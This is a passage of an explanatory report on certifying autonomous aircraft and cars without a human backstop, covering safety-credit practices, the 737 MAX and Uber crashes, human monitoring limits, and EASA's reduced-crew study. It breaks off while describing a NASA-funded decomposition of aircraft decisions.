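# Certifying autonomous aircraft and road vehicles without relying on a human backstop

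## How aircraft and cars are approved, and what is left to the pilot or driver

Civil aircraft and road vehicles need some form of official acceptance before the public may use them. Authorities examine an aircraft's design and separately test and license its pilot, and cars and drivers go through something similar. These procedures developed over a century in which every airliner had a pilot on board and every car had a driver, so they make the manufacturer responsible for equipment such as the wings, brakes and wiring, and leave most of what needs judgement to the person at the controls. That includes noticing when the automation has gone wrong and correcting it. A pilot, driver or operator in that role is a *human backstop*.

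Engineers are now building aircraft and cars without a pilot or driver, or with one who only monitors. Someone still has to decide whether these machines are safe enough, and the existing approval procedures help less with that than one might expect.

*Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities*, a 2025 white paper from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), defines an autonomous system as one that "achieves goals within delegated and bounded authority" with little or no outside control. *A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems* (Costello and Adams, 2023) gives two American military drones as examples of automation because they follow preplanned routes by fixed rules while an operator supervises, whereas an autonomous function works out a new course of action when no plan covers the situation. The paper also uses standard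 terms for the person's role. A human *in the loop* has to act for the system to work, a human *on the loop* can guide a system that is able to act without them, and a human *out of the loop* cannot step in.

### One approval for the machine, another for the person

*Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems* (Patchett, Jump and Fisher, 2015) distinguishes the requirement that an aircraft be "safe to fly" from the requirement that it be "flown safely". Design rules cover the first, while the rules of the air, operating procedures and the pilot's licence cover the second. In practice, aviation has more than two approval procedures. *A Safety Intent-Based Application of Part 23 "Pilot" and "Flightcrew" Requirements* (2025), a white paper from the standards body ASTM, shows airworthiness, production, operations, airspace and the certification of airmen as separate processes, each with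 its own requirements. An airline with an approved aircraft and licensed pilots, for example, may still need approval as an airline. This section focuses on the division between the machine and the person operating it.

According to the National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014), an expert committee's survey of the obstacles to more autonomous flight, twentieth-century aviation relied almost entirely on human operators for its system-level "intelligence". The standards for aircraft and crew therefore hardly depended on each other, so authorities could assess the two separately.

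Certifying people is an older practice than certifying machines. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) traces it to the guilds of twelfth-century Europe, where membership vouched for a craftsman's skill; the need to certify machines arose once they took over some of the work. A driving licence permits more than the test covers. The test typically takes less than an hour, and the examiner watches the candidate join traffic, turn, park and stop on roads near the test centre, in that day's weather. The state then lets the candidate drive at night, in snow and through unfamiliar towns. The examiner has to infer that the candidate can handle these untested conditions. The inference is reasonable because the candidate is human, and anyone who drives well enough to pass has also had some seventeen years to learn that children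 run after balls and that ice is slippery.

Pilots do far more than drivers to earn a licence, with ground school, flight training and logged hours before the *check ride*, a flight with an examiner. But licensing them still involves a similar inference from what they have shown to how they will act in other conditions. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (Costello, 2020) describes clearing a US Navy aircraft for flight as an engineering process, and qualifying a Navy pilot as "largely a trust process". The commanding officer who signs the qualification trusts the pilot's decisions outside normal conditions.

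Aviation Week's opinion piece *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety* proposes human certification as a model for certifying neural networks. It points out that examiners rely on a pilot's check ride and curriculum and do not inspect the pilot's brain activity. But the proposal borrows the test without the thing that makes it informative about people. Costello analysed flight tests of an autonomous helicopter system landing in confined zones, a task reserved for qualified pilots. The system could land under controlled conditions, but it could not complete the task when it met conditions that nobody had anticipated, where a pilot would use judgement. This is one system and one task, and later systems may do better, but such a failure is to be expected if passing a test tells an examiner less about a machine than about a person.

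### How an authority approves an aircraft design

*Type certification* is an authority's finding that a design meets the safety rules. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. The finding is based on regulations and standards. Regulations set out what the law requires. Fisher and colleagues describe standards as documents, usually written by panels of experts, that guide applicants in proving compliance.

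For small aeroplanes in the United States, which come under Part 23 of the federal aviation rules, ASTM lays the process out as a chain of questions. The *certification basis* states the outcome that counts as safe. The *means of compliance* give the specific criteria that a design must meet to get there, often from an industry standard. The *methods of compliance* are the analyses and tests by which the applicant shows that the design meets the criteria. Take the linkages between the cockpit controls and the control surfaces. The goal is that they do not break in use; a standard can supply a load that they must bear; a pull test on the ground can show that they bear it. (The load in question comes, of course, from a pilot's arms and legs.)

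For electronics and software the central rule is paragraph 1309, which appears as 25.1309 in the rules for large airliners. It ties how often a system may fail to how bad the failure would be. Engineers go through the functions of the aircraft and ask of each one, as Patchett and colleagues put it, whether the system might perform the function when it should not, fail to perform it when it should, or perform it incorrectly. Landing gear could come down in cruise, stay up on approach, or come down on one side only. Each outcome is a *failure condition*, and analysts sort failure conditions into classes by their effects. Advisory material attaches a number to each class:

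| Class of failure condition | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Design assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew under too much strain to do its work reliably | 1 in 10,000,000 | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, or significant extra work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C |
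| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, or slight extra work | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | None | No target | E |

Patchett and colleagues gave these probabilities in 2015, and the rule and its guidance have been amended since. A fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year would log three million hours annually. At the limit in the top row, that fleet would suffer any given catastrophic failure condition about once in 330 years.

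The right-hand column exists because software does not wear out. Engineers can measure how often a pump fails, but a programming error is present in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever certain inputs trigger it, so it is hard to give it a failure rate per hour. Costello and Adams explain that civil practice therefore gives hardware items a maximum failure probability and software items a *design assurance level* (DAL), which sets how rigorous their development and testing must be. Level A is the most demanding and is very expensive. Designers can reduce the burden through architecture, for instance by building several different versions of a function and keeping them physically apart, so that one fault cannot disable them all. American military authorities may formally accept the risk of software that falls short of its required rigour, but civil authorities cannot,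 so the aircraft may not be certified.

Industry documents set out much of this procedure. ARP4754B, from the engineering society SAE International, describes how engineers developing an aircraft and its systems break functions down, assign levels to them, check that the requirements are right and then check that the design meets them. Its companion on safety assessment, ARP4761A, gives methods for finding failure conditions and working out how likely they are. DO-178C covers only software and sets objectives for each assurance level. Fisher and colleagues call compliance with these objectives the "primary means of obtaining approval" for software in civil aviation.

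Fisher and colleagues observe that this kind of certification often assumes that the set of hazards is finite, that engineers can identify every hazard beforehand, and that the set stays fixed for the life of the system. Patchett and colleagues say that an exhaustive and exact analysis is impossible because failures play out differently in different situations. Yet airliners certified in this way have a very good record. Part of the reason must be that the list of hazards never had to be complete, because two trained pilots were there to deal with whatever it left out. The analysis barely covers what those pilots do. Patchett and colleagues note that the human is not formally part of the process, and nobody certifies a pilot's decisions as properties of the aircraft. The analysis therefore provides little basis for assessing those decisions when software makes them.

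### How a car gets onto the road

Europe and Japan use *type approval*, which resembles the aviation model. A manufacturer that wants to sell a new car in the European Union submits it to a member state's approval authority. Technical services test the car against the regulations, and the authority issues an approval that is valid across the Union. The manufacturer must then show that production cars match the approved type. Japan's transport ministry also examines new models before sale. Both apply regulations made under a 1958 United Nations agreement, whose parties recognise one another's approvals for equipment such as brakes and lamps.

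The United States does not require approval before a car is sold. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the federal safety standards, and manufacturers certify that their own cars comply. The agency buys cars on the market and tests them, investigates defects and can order a recall. Fisher and colleagues define certification as a determination by an independent body, and by that definition American *self-certification* is hardly certification. The difference matters most when a technology is new. A European manufacturer must first satisfy an authority, under a rule or an exemption that fits the product, whereas an American one may sell whatever the standards do not forbid, and the agency has to find any fault afterwards.

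In the United States, the federal government regulates the car and the states license the driver, a division that follows the constitutional boundary between federal and state power. Software that drives fits poorly into both systems because it is part of the car but does the driver's job.

How much of the driving a car does itself is usually described on a scale from SAE International, which runs from Level 0, no driving automation, to Level 5. At Levels 1 and 2 the car helps with steering, speed or both, and the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over on request, and so is still a backstop. A Level 4 car needs no human backstop within stated conditions, and a Level 5 car has no such limits. From Level 3 upwards, the hardware and software together are called an *automated driving system* (ADS).

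The stated conditions, called the *operational design domain* (ODD), are the roads, weather and speeds, or for an aircraft the airspace, in which the automation is meant to work. A developer who cannot build a car that drives itself everywhere can try to build one that needs no driver in a single sunny suburb. Fisher and colleagues make the general point that a system with a narrower scope may reach a higher level of autonomy.

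Many of these systems contain a *learned component*, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as the software that picks out pedestrians in a camera image. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* treats systems that learn their capabilities as a new challenge. DO-178C does not fit them well because it was written for software that people program line by line. Learning and autonomy are separate, however. AIAA points out that engineers can build autonomous systems without machine learning, and that plenty of artificial intelligence only advises a person, who then acts.

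### The step that nobody writes down

American design rules for airliners require the cockpit to give pilots a clear and undistorted view, wide enough for safe manoeuvring. The operating rules require pilots to use that view to "see and avoid" other aircraft. *Testimony of John K. Lauber*, which presented the National Research Council study to a US House committee, called this duty the cornerstone of collision avoidance in the national aviation system.

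The implicit safety argument is roughly that the aircraft will not hit another one because its windows let a pilot see other traffic, and a competent pilot will look out, notice an aircraft on a converging path, judge the geometry and turn away in time. The manufacturer demonstrates the claim about the windows with measurements, but the design file contains no equivalent evidence for the claim about the pilot. The windows rule sets no distance at which the pilot must spot a small aeroplane against haze and no acceptable rate of missing one, and the pilot's licence is accepted in place of such evidence and limits.

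The unstated step by which a system counts as safe because a competent person is in charge can be called the *implied argument of human trust*. This reasoning is well documented, though the phrase is not a legal term. The National Research Council committee wrote that the regulatory framework "implicitly assumes" that system intelligence resides exclusively in people, mainly pilots and air traffic controllers. It also wrote that the framework makes the pilot solely responsible for how the crew uses the automation on board. Road rules work in much the same way. A brake standard sets how quickly the car must stop once someone presses the pedal, but mostly leaves the driver to judge when to press it.

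A rule about cockpit windows does not apply to an aircraft without a cockpit, so the design breaks no rule by having none. The duty to avoid other traffic remains, but nothing on the aircraft has replaced the pilot in carrying it out. The National Research Council committee put detecting and avoiding other aircraft among the most daunting obstacles to bringing unmanned aircraft into shared airspace.

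Sources disagree about how much new rule-making this requires. Patchett and colleagues consider the existing regulations often inappropriate for unmanned aircraft, because they all assume a pilot on board and in control. The ASTM paper, several of whose contributors work for companies developing such aircraft, maintains that the existing rules and tools suffice if one interprets each requirement in terms of the hazard it was meant to prevent. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the ASTM paper deals with the aircraft's airworthiness and expressly sets aside command authority, pilot qualification and operational approval, the areas that have so far contained most of the legal requirements for pilots. The FAA has begun to consider airworthiness and the pilot's role together, and wrote its *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) partly to supply terms that fit both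 aircraft certification and pilot ratings.

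## How much of today's safety argument rests on the human

Most approval rules implicitly depend on a competent pilot or driver, but risk analysis gives that dependence a value. When engineers assess the danger of a failure, they may assume that someone at the controls will notice it and respond, so they rate the risk lower. This reduction is called a *safety credit*. Its size is easy to read in car design, where the credit has its own columns in a published table, but harder to see in aircraft design, where it is part of the judgement of how severe a failure is.

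### Controllability in the analysis of a car

ISO 26262 is a voluntary industry standard for hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. An engineer who follows it rates each hazard in a given driving situation on three scales. *Severity* runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). *Exposure*, from E0 to E4, is how likely the vehicle is to be in that situation. *Controllability*, from C0 to C3, is how readily the driver or other people nearby can avoid the harm by reacting in time. An annex gives rough figures for controllability. At least 99% of drivers should be able to avoid the harm at C1 and at least 90% at C2, while C3 covers anything harder.

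The three ratings together give an *Automotive Safety Integrity Level* (ASIL), which sets how rigorously the manufacturer must develop and test the system. The letters run the opposite way from aviation's, so D is the strictest level and A the mildest. Below A, ordinary quality management (QM) is enough. These are the levels for hazards of the highest severity, S3:

| Exposure | C1, simply controllable | C2, normally controllable | C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable |
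|---|---|---|---|
| E1, very low | QM | QM | A |
| E2, low | QM | A | B |
| E3, medium | A | B | C |
| E4, high | B | C | D |

The table is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A and anything lower gives QM. Each step of controllability is therefore worth one level, the same as a step of severity.

The Volpe National Transportation Systems Center, a US government research centre, applied this procedure for NHTSA to automated lane centring, which steers continuously to keep a car in its lane. In one hazard it studied, the system steers too little and the car leaves the lane or the road. In the example, a car travelling at more than 100 km/h on a divided highway hits a rigid object beside the road. People may die, so the severity is S3. Cars spend more than a tenth of their operating time in such conditions, so the exposure is E4. For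 a Level 2 car designed to keep the driver engaged, the analysts rated the hazard ASIL B, which at S3 and E4 corresponds to C1. For a Level 2 car whose driver may have stopped paying attention, they rated controllability at C3 and the hazard at ASIL D, although the road, obstacle and fault were the same.

Moving from B to D means using stricter methods throughout development. The standard's suggested limit on dangerous failures from random hardware faults also falls, from one in 10 million hours to one in 100 million.

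Four of the study's five hazards moved from B to D in this way. The fifth, steering too much, was rated D even with an engaged driver, presumably because a sudden swerve at speed leaves too little time to correct it. An engaged driver therefore lowers the rating substantially, but only for failures slow enough to correct.

The safety argument also depends on how quickly a driver reacts, and NHTSA cites research with very different estimates. One study of lane-departure warnings found that a disengaged driver took about 0.7 seconds to steer after a sound or vibration. Other studies suggest that a driver may take about ten seconds to return their attention to the road. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 23 metres in 0.7 seconds and more than 300 metres in ten seconds.

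The standard gives no clear guidance on controllability for automated vehicles, so the Volpe analysts chose C3 for every car at Levels 4 and 5. That is cautious, but C3 is the highest rating on the scale, so a fault that 85% of drivers could handle is rated the same as a fault in a car with no driver. The move from ASIL B to ASIL D is therefore a minimum estimate of the driver's contribution.

This calculation leaves out much of a driver's work, because ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. A driver who slows down near a school or gives a wobbling cyclist more room is preventing crashes in a car whose parts all work.

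### Crew action in the analysis of an aircraft

Aircraft analysts have no separate rating for controllability. When they classify a failure condition, they may count only the effects that remain after the crew has responded. The FAA guidance in force when Boeing developed the 737 MAX let manufacturers assume that the crew would respond appropriately. One condition was that manufacturers design controls and warnings to minimise crew errors.

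If the analyst assumes that the crew will contain an otherwise catastrophic failure with some extra work, the analyst may classify it as major, which raises its permitted frequency by a factor of 10,000. For a failure that occurs at this new limit, the chance of losing the aircraft stays at one in a billion only if the crew mishandles it no more than once in 10,000 times. The procedure does not require anyone to write down that figure or test it.

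By 2002, a joint FAA and industry study had found that manufacturers had no method for estimating the probability of human error in operating a particular design, and that the qualitative methods were not very satisfactory either. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, recounts this finding in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), written after two crashes in which the crews had not responded as Boeing expected.

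### The Boeing 737 MAX

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and they tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. It worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from either of the two angle-of-attack sensors could trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS would act again five seconds later if the reading stayed high.

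Boeing classed unintended activation of MCAS as a major failure. According to the NTSB, the company assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away any heavy force on the control column and, if the nose-down inputs continued, would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow a memorised procedure that included cutting off electric power to the trim. Boeing used these assumptions across all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

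Boeing also had pilots assess the failure in a simulator, where engineers moved the stabiliser at the speed and for the time that MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and watched the nose drop. But the engineers did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would have set off several other warnings. The test could show whether pilots could deal with a moving stabiliser, but it gave little evidence on whether they would recognise that problem among others. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, pilots assessed it again in a motion simulator and the hazard class stayed the same.

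On 29 October 2018 the left angle-of-attack sensor of a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column began to shake, warning of an approaching stall, and the instruments on the two sides showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, the automated system MCAS began to push the nose down. It did so more than twenty times in the last six minutes. The crew countered each input until the final few, which they did not fully reverse. All 189 people on board died.

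The crew of the Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, faced a similar failure and came closer to the response Boeing had assumed. They discussed the cutout switches and appear from the flight data to have used them. By then the aircraft was so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim was apparently on again, and another automatic input pitched the nose down.

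The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect the pilots' responses. In September 2019 it made seven recommendations to the FAA:

- Boeing should reassess the MAX wherever it had assumed an immediate and correct response, taking account of every alert that could accompany the failure, and change the design, procedures or training where necessary.
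- Manufacturers of all other airliners with American type certificates should do the same.
- The FAA should tell foreign authorities about the problem.
- The FAA should develop sound methods for validating assumptions about pilots.
- It should then write those methods into its rules and guidance.
- It should develop design standards for systems that show pilots which failure to deal with first.
- It should then require such systems on airliners.

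None of these would stop designers from taking credit for crew action. The board accepted that practice but wanted evidence that pilots would do what the analysis required. Its findings rested on preliminary accident reports, and it acknowledged that system design, training and experience can also affect how crews respond. But a wrong assumption about people also weakens the hardware requirements. Had Boeing classed the failure as catastrophic, aviation's fail-safe rules would not have allowed one faulty sensor to cause it.

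### Rescues

On the flight before the Lion Air accident, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. The control column shook throughout, the readings disagreed, and MCAS pushed the nose down several times. The captain noticed the automatic trimming and used the cutout switches to cut power to the trim system. When he restored the power, the problem returned, so he cut the power again. The crew ran three checklists, flew on with manual trim and landed.

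Here the human backstop worked as Boeing had assumed, although the crew identified the problem only after several inputs. The rescue is unusually well documented because investigators reconstructed the flight after the next one crashed. Without that crash, the only record would probably have been an entry in a maintenance log.

Pilots' organisations argue that their members routinely do less dramatic versions of this. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, told the assembly of the UN's aviation agency that pilots mitigate risks on every flight by adapting to changes in weather, passenger behaviour and equipment. IFALPA has an interest in saying so, but a joint FAA and industry working group on flight deck automation also found in 2013 that pilots frequently mitigate risks and that the aviation system relies on their doing so.

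In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA observed that analysts attribute up to 80% of accidents at least partly to human error, and that people use this figure to argue for removing pilots. But accidents are a tiny and unrepresentative sample of flights, and nobody collects comparable data on the behaviour that keeps other flights uneventful. The NASA team looked for ways to gather such data, including interviews with pilots and controllers about how they had anticipated and handled disturbances on routine flights. These interviews can reveal what people do, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it prevents an accident.

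### Monitoring and taking over

The same people are much less dependable when their main job is to watch a machine. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed targets. He asked volunteers to watch a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and to report the occasional double step. After half an hour they were already missing more of the double steps.

Reliable automation seems to make this worse. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues gave volunteers a simulated flying task while automation watched the engine gauges for them. Participants caught about four-fifths of the automation's failures when its reliability varied, but only about a third when it was constant. These were short laboratory sessions and the participants were not airline pilots, so the exact fractions do not carry over to a cockpit. But the National Research Council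 describes the same tendency in operation, where people come to rely on automation and lose practice in the manual skills they would need if it failed. Both effects can make them reluctant to take over even when the automation is clearly faulty, and some systems degrade so gradually that there is no obvious moment to take over.

The chance that the automation fails and the chance that the person misses the failure are not independent, so an engineer cannot simply multiply them. A person who has watched the automation succeed for months is more likely to miss a failure. Making the automation more reliable can therefore reduce the safety credit that its human monitor deserves.

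Experiments also show that drivers vary widely in how long they take to resume control. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) put 26 drivers in a simulated automated car at 70 miles per hour and asked them to take over when nothing urgent was happening. Some took over in about two seconds, while the slowest took nearly 26. Drivers generally took longer if they had been reading. The long times partly reflect drivers who saw no need to hurry, and an urgent warning would probably have shortened them. But a designer still has to allow for slow drivers, so the average time would be a poor guide.

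The crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 shows what can happen when a developer relies on a human monitor. An Uber test car under automated control struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never predicted her path correctly. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and its software delayed hard braking for a second to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to deal with such cases.

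The operator of the Uber test car had been looking down at a phone streaming a television programme, and looked up about a second before the collision. Federal investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency. Uber had earlier cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one, who was expected to stay alert for hours while the car needed no help. Laboratory studies had found for seventy years that people perform badly at this kind of task.

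### Taking one pilot away for part of the flight

A European study of the second pilot is the clearest attempt to work out what a human backstop contributes. Aircraft manufacturers had proposed *extended minimum-crew operations*, in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. This would let airlines make some long flights with fewer pilots. EASA commissioned a consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to find out whether the arrangement could be as safe as keeping two pilots in the cockpit.

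*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) draws on literature reviews, industry interviews, a survey and two simulator experiments. The researchers examined each task and emergency of a flight, asked what would change if the second pilot were asleep, and identified three main losses.

The first was someone to notice that the pilot had become ill. In one simulation study, colleagues took an average of 90 seconds to notice, and the researchers used that as the standard for a replacement. Cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors did not yet meet that standard, particularly when a pilot was only partly incapacitated. A colleague can notice sweating or an illogical input, and can ask whether anything is wrong.

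A lone pilot also has nobody to cross-check decisions. During a simulated medical emergency in the cabin, one pilot flying alone chose the wrong diversion airport, and the mistake stood until the resting pilot returned and the two worked through the decision together. The researchers thought software might check some predictable tasks, but knew of no technical or procedural solution for the rest.

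The sleeping pilot can also be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, an effect known as *sleep inertia*. The trial procedure barred the returning pilot from acting or joining in decisions for the first 15 minutes. Most participants in one experiment found this rule hard to follow, and a captain who wakes to an emergency is unlikely to obey it.

Some results were more favourable. Pilots flying alone in one experiment rated their workload as comfortable or lower, though they were bored. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a rest period. But there were few participants, and the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began. European rules already allow a pilot to nap at the controls for up to 45 minutes, so two alert pilots are not always present today. The proposed periods of flying alone were much longer, at two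 hours or more.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker finding than that the operation is dangerous. The manufacturers argue that the automation already in cockpits, combined with further systems, new procedures and training, could support the operation. They had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to help pilots hand over to each other, so the researchers could not estimate how well these would work. Ferraiuolo's *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (2025) lists Airbus, Dassault, Embraer and two pilots' federations among the organisations consulted. In *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025), AFM.aero expected Airbus to continue its research.

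IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, cites the same conclusion and adds that the risks are "beyond tolerable levels", a judgement the study did not make. EASA limits the finding to current cockpit designs and to what the research could cover. It now wants manufacturers to develop systems that monitor pilots' alertness and reduce their workload, and to gather experience with them while two pilots are still flying. It would consider new ways of crewing the aircraft only after that.

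### Why the gap is hard to measure

The European researchers saw the second pilot correct the choice of airport because they had arranged the flight and were watching it. On an ordinary flight, the same correction would have taken a minute of conversation and left little record. Investigators examine human errors closely after an accident, but they usually have nothing to investigate when a person prevents one.

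A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose that an airline industry has ten accidents in ten million flights. Investigators put eight down to crew error, and the other two began with a fault or a storm that the crew could not overcome. It is tempting to conclude that removing the crews would prevent eight accidents out of ten. But the two failures may have been the remainder of a much larger number of dangerous situations, most of which crews resolved:

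| Share of dangerous situations that crews resolve | Dangerous situations in total | Accidents if nobody resolves them |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 10 |
| 99% | 200 | 200 |
| 99.9% | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Without crews, the industry has no more accidents in the first row and 200 times as many in the last. The existing record of eight errors and two failed rescues is the same in every row. The example assumes that the replacement neither makes errors nor resolves any of these situations. A real system would do some of both, and its designer needs to know how many situations it must resolve to match the crews.

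Better records could narrow the range of estimates. Airlines already store data from routine flights, which may show a sudden correction to the flight path. The earlier and better a pilot's decision, the less evidence it leaves in that data. If a captain takes extra fuel because the forecast looks doubtful and then lands without needing it, the data will show an uneventful flight.

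## Turning a pilot's or driver's duties into design requirements

A captain may take extra fuel when the forecast is doubtful. If an airline removes the captain, an engineer has to turn that habit into a requirement for the machine, specifying how well the machine must perform it and in what conditions. The most direct way to replace a human backstop is to list all such duties and make each one a testable requirement. Many of these duties have never been written down, and attempts to list them have quite different starting points.

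### Automating tasks, not aircraft

In its 2025 framework, the FAA treats automation as a property of tasks. It discourages broad terms such as "autonomous aircraft" because they do not help set requirements. An aircraft may hold its course automatically while its pilot still decides where to divert. Even "navigating the aircraft" can be too broad a task, and designers may have to divide it before they can specify what the automation and the pilot must each do. The framework also covers software that only supplies information. A wrong take-off speed on a pilot's tablet can cause a crash even if the autopilot works correctly.

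The FAA then proposes four categories for any given task:

| Category | Can the automation do the task? | Must the pilot supervise? | Can the pilot do the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No, it only helps | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes, though perhaps not in all conditions | Not while it is operating | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes | No | No |

A designer may leave some hard cases out of the automation as long as the pilot can still do the task. With supervised automation, the pilot has to catch the machine's mistakes, which people do badly. With alternative automation, the pilot doesn't have to monitor the machine but does the task wherever the automation cannot, so someone or something has to recognise those conditions early enough for a handover. With autonomous automation, the pilot has no means of doing the task, so the automation must "reliably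 identify and execute appropriate behaviors for all possible operational conditions".

Working task by task lets a manufacturer make a case for one function without defending a whole pilotless aircraft. But tasks interact, and the FAA warns that the combined complexity of many automated tasks can become a significant risk. It expects the pilot to understand and manage them as a whole. On an aircraft without a pilot, deciding which of several problems to deal with first is another task that needs a requirement.

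### Whether anything can handle all possible conditions

For some tasks the demand is realistic. Electronic controls meter the fuel in modern jet engines, and the pilot cannot meter it by hand if they fail. Fuel metering is arguably already an autonomous task by the FAA's definition. The relevant conditions are mostly temperatures, pressures, shaft speeds and the thrust setting, and engineers know the range of each and can test to its limits.

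Picking a field for an emergency landing is different because there is no agreed list of what might be in the field. Suppose an engineer describes a flight by twenty factors, such as visibility, wind and runway condition, and allows each only five settings. That gives about 95 trillion combinations. A simulator running a million per second would need three years to test them all, and would still omit any factor the engineer hadn't thought of.

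Within limits, mathematical proof can do better than testing. In *model checking*, as Fisher and colleagues describe it, a program explores every state that a model of the system can reach, and either proves that the system always meets a requirement or produces an example of how it fails. But the proof doesn't cover anything the model leaves out, such as wet grass. Fisher and colleagues also say that, except for a small class of systems, nobody can yet explore every state of a system of realistic industrial size.

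The best reason not to take the demand literally is in the FAA's own framework. The FAA observes that aircraft occasionally meet conditions outside the boundaries their designers and operators had in mind, and that the pilot then has to manage with whatever is available. Such conditions will still arise when there is no pilot.

A more workable reading is that the automation must handle a stated set of conditions properly and respond safely to everything else. In an unfamiliar condition, the "appropriate" behaviour might be to land at the nearest suitable place, which is something a designer can aim for. The automation would have to detect that it has left its stated conditions, and an aircraft, unlike a car, has to keep flying for some minutes before it can stop. An authority could expect solid evidence for the stated conditions and a more general argument about the rest. The FAA also wants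 designers and operators to watch for unforeseen conditions in service and learn from them, so it evidently expects some to appear only after approval.

### Recovering the purpose of a rule

Many of a pilot's duties are reflected in the existing design rules. Cook, Dietrich and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety Intent-Based Application of Part 23 “Pilot” and “Flightcrew” Requirements for Uncrewed Aircraft*, collected the rules for small aeroplanes that mention or imply a crew on board. This is the white paper from AC377, ASTM's group on autonomy in aviation, whose contributors consider the existing rules sufficient. For each rule, they asked what hazard it was meant to prevent, which they call its *safety intent*. They then looked for a way to show that an aircraft without a crew prevents the same hazard.

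One rule, for example, lets a pilot put out a fire without leaving the seat. Its purpose is to get the fire put out, so an uncrewed aircraft can comply through a ground test of automatic detection and suppression equipment. Where rules refer to a pilot of average skill, the aircraft must instead repeat its published performance reliably, and the manufacturer may have to show this with extensive simulation and matching flight tests. About two-fifths of the requirements concern information going to or from the crew. These can apply to a ground control station if someone there has duties to perform, and they no longer apply if a function is fully automated and nobody on board has duties.

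Some rules written for pilots do not translate neatly into design requirements. A rule about restarting a stopped engine requires an onboard means for a pilot to turn the engine off and on. An uncrewed aircraft can comply, but Cook and colleagues leave open whether a remotely operated engine switch is in the interest of safety, since an intruder might use it.

Cook and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the credit that analysts give for a pilot's response. In their example, removing the pilot turns a minor failure into a catastrophic one, so its maximum allowed rate falls from one in 1,000 flight hours to one in ten million. These limits are for small aeroplanes and are looser than those for airliners. Some people have proposed making every target ten times stricter for uncrewed aircraft. Cook and colleagues call that arbitrary, because the ordinary procedure already tightens this target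 by a factor of 10,000. Their arithmetic is right, but the procedure only works if analysts can tell which of their old classifications depended on a pilot.

A more basic weakness is that the method starts from the text of the rules, so it has nothing to reinterpret when no design rule mentions a duty. The contributors reply that operating rules supply the missing duties and that authorities check these when they approve the operation. But they concede that it is difficult to show that a list of functions is complete, and that no industry guidelines yet deal with the number of combinations the operating environment can produce.

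Some duties are also missing from the operating rules. Fisher and colleagues mention that a pilot knows passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, and can recognise a sound as bad without having heard it before. A pilot would also notice the loss of a wing, although no rule requires anyone to check for it continually. They cite a case in which an engine exploded and set off many apparently unrelated alerts. The pilot worked out what had happened and landed safely. Software that handled each alert separately might have met all its requirements and still lost the aircraft.

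### Starting from the decisions

An engineer can also begin with the decisions an aircraft has to make. Vajda and Maris did this under contract to NASA in *A Systematic Approach to Developing Paths Towards Airborne Vehicle Autonomy* (2021). They took the high-level functions in an early edition of the ARP4754 guidelines, added functions for aircraft without pilots, removed some that involve no such decisions, and repeatedly subdivided the rest.

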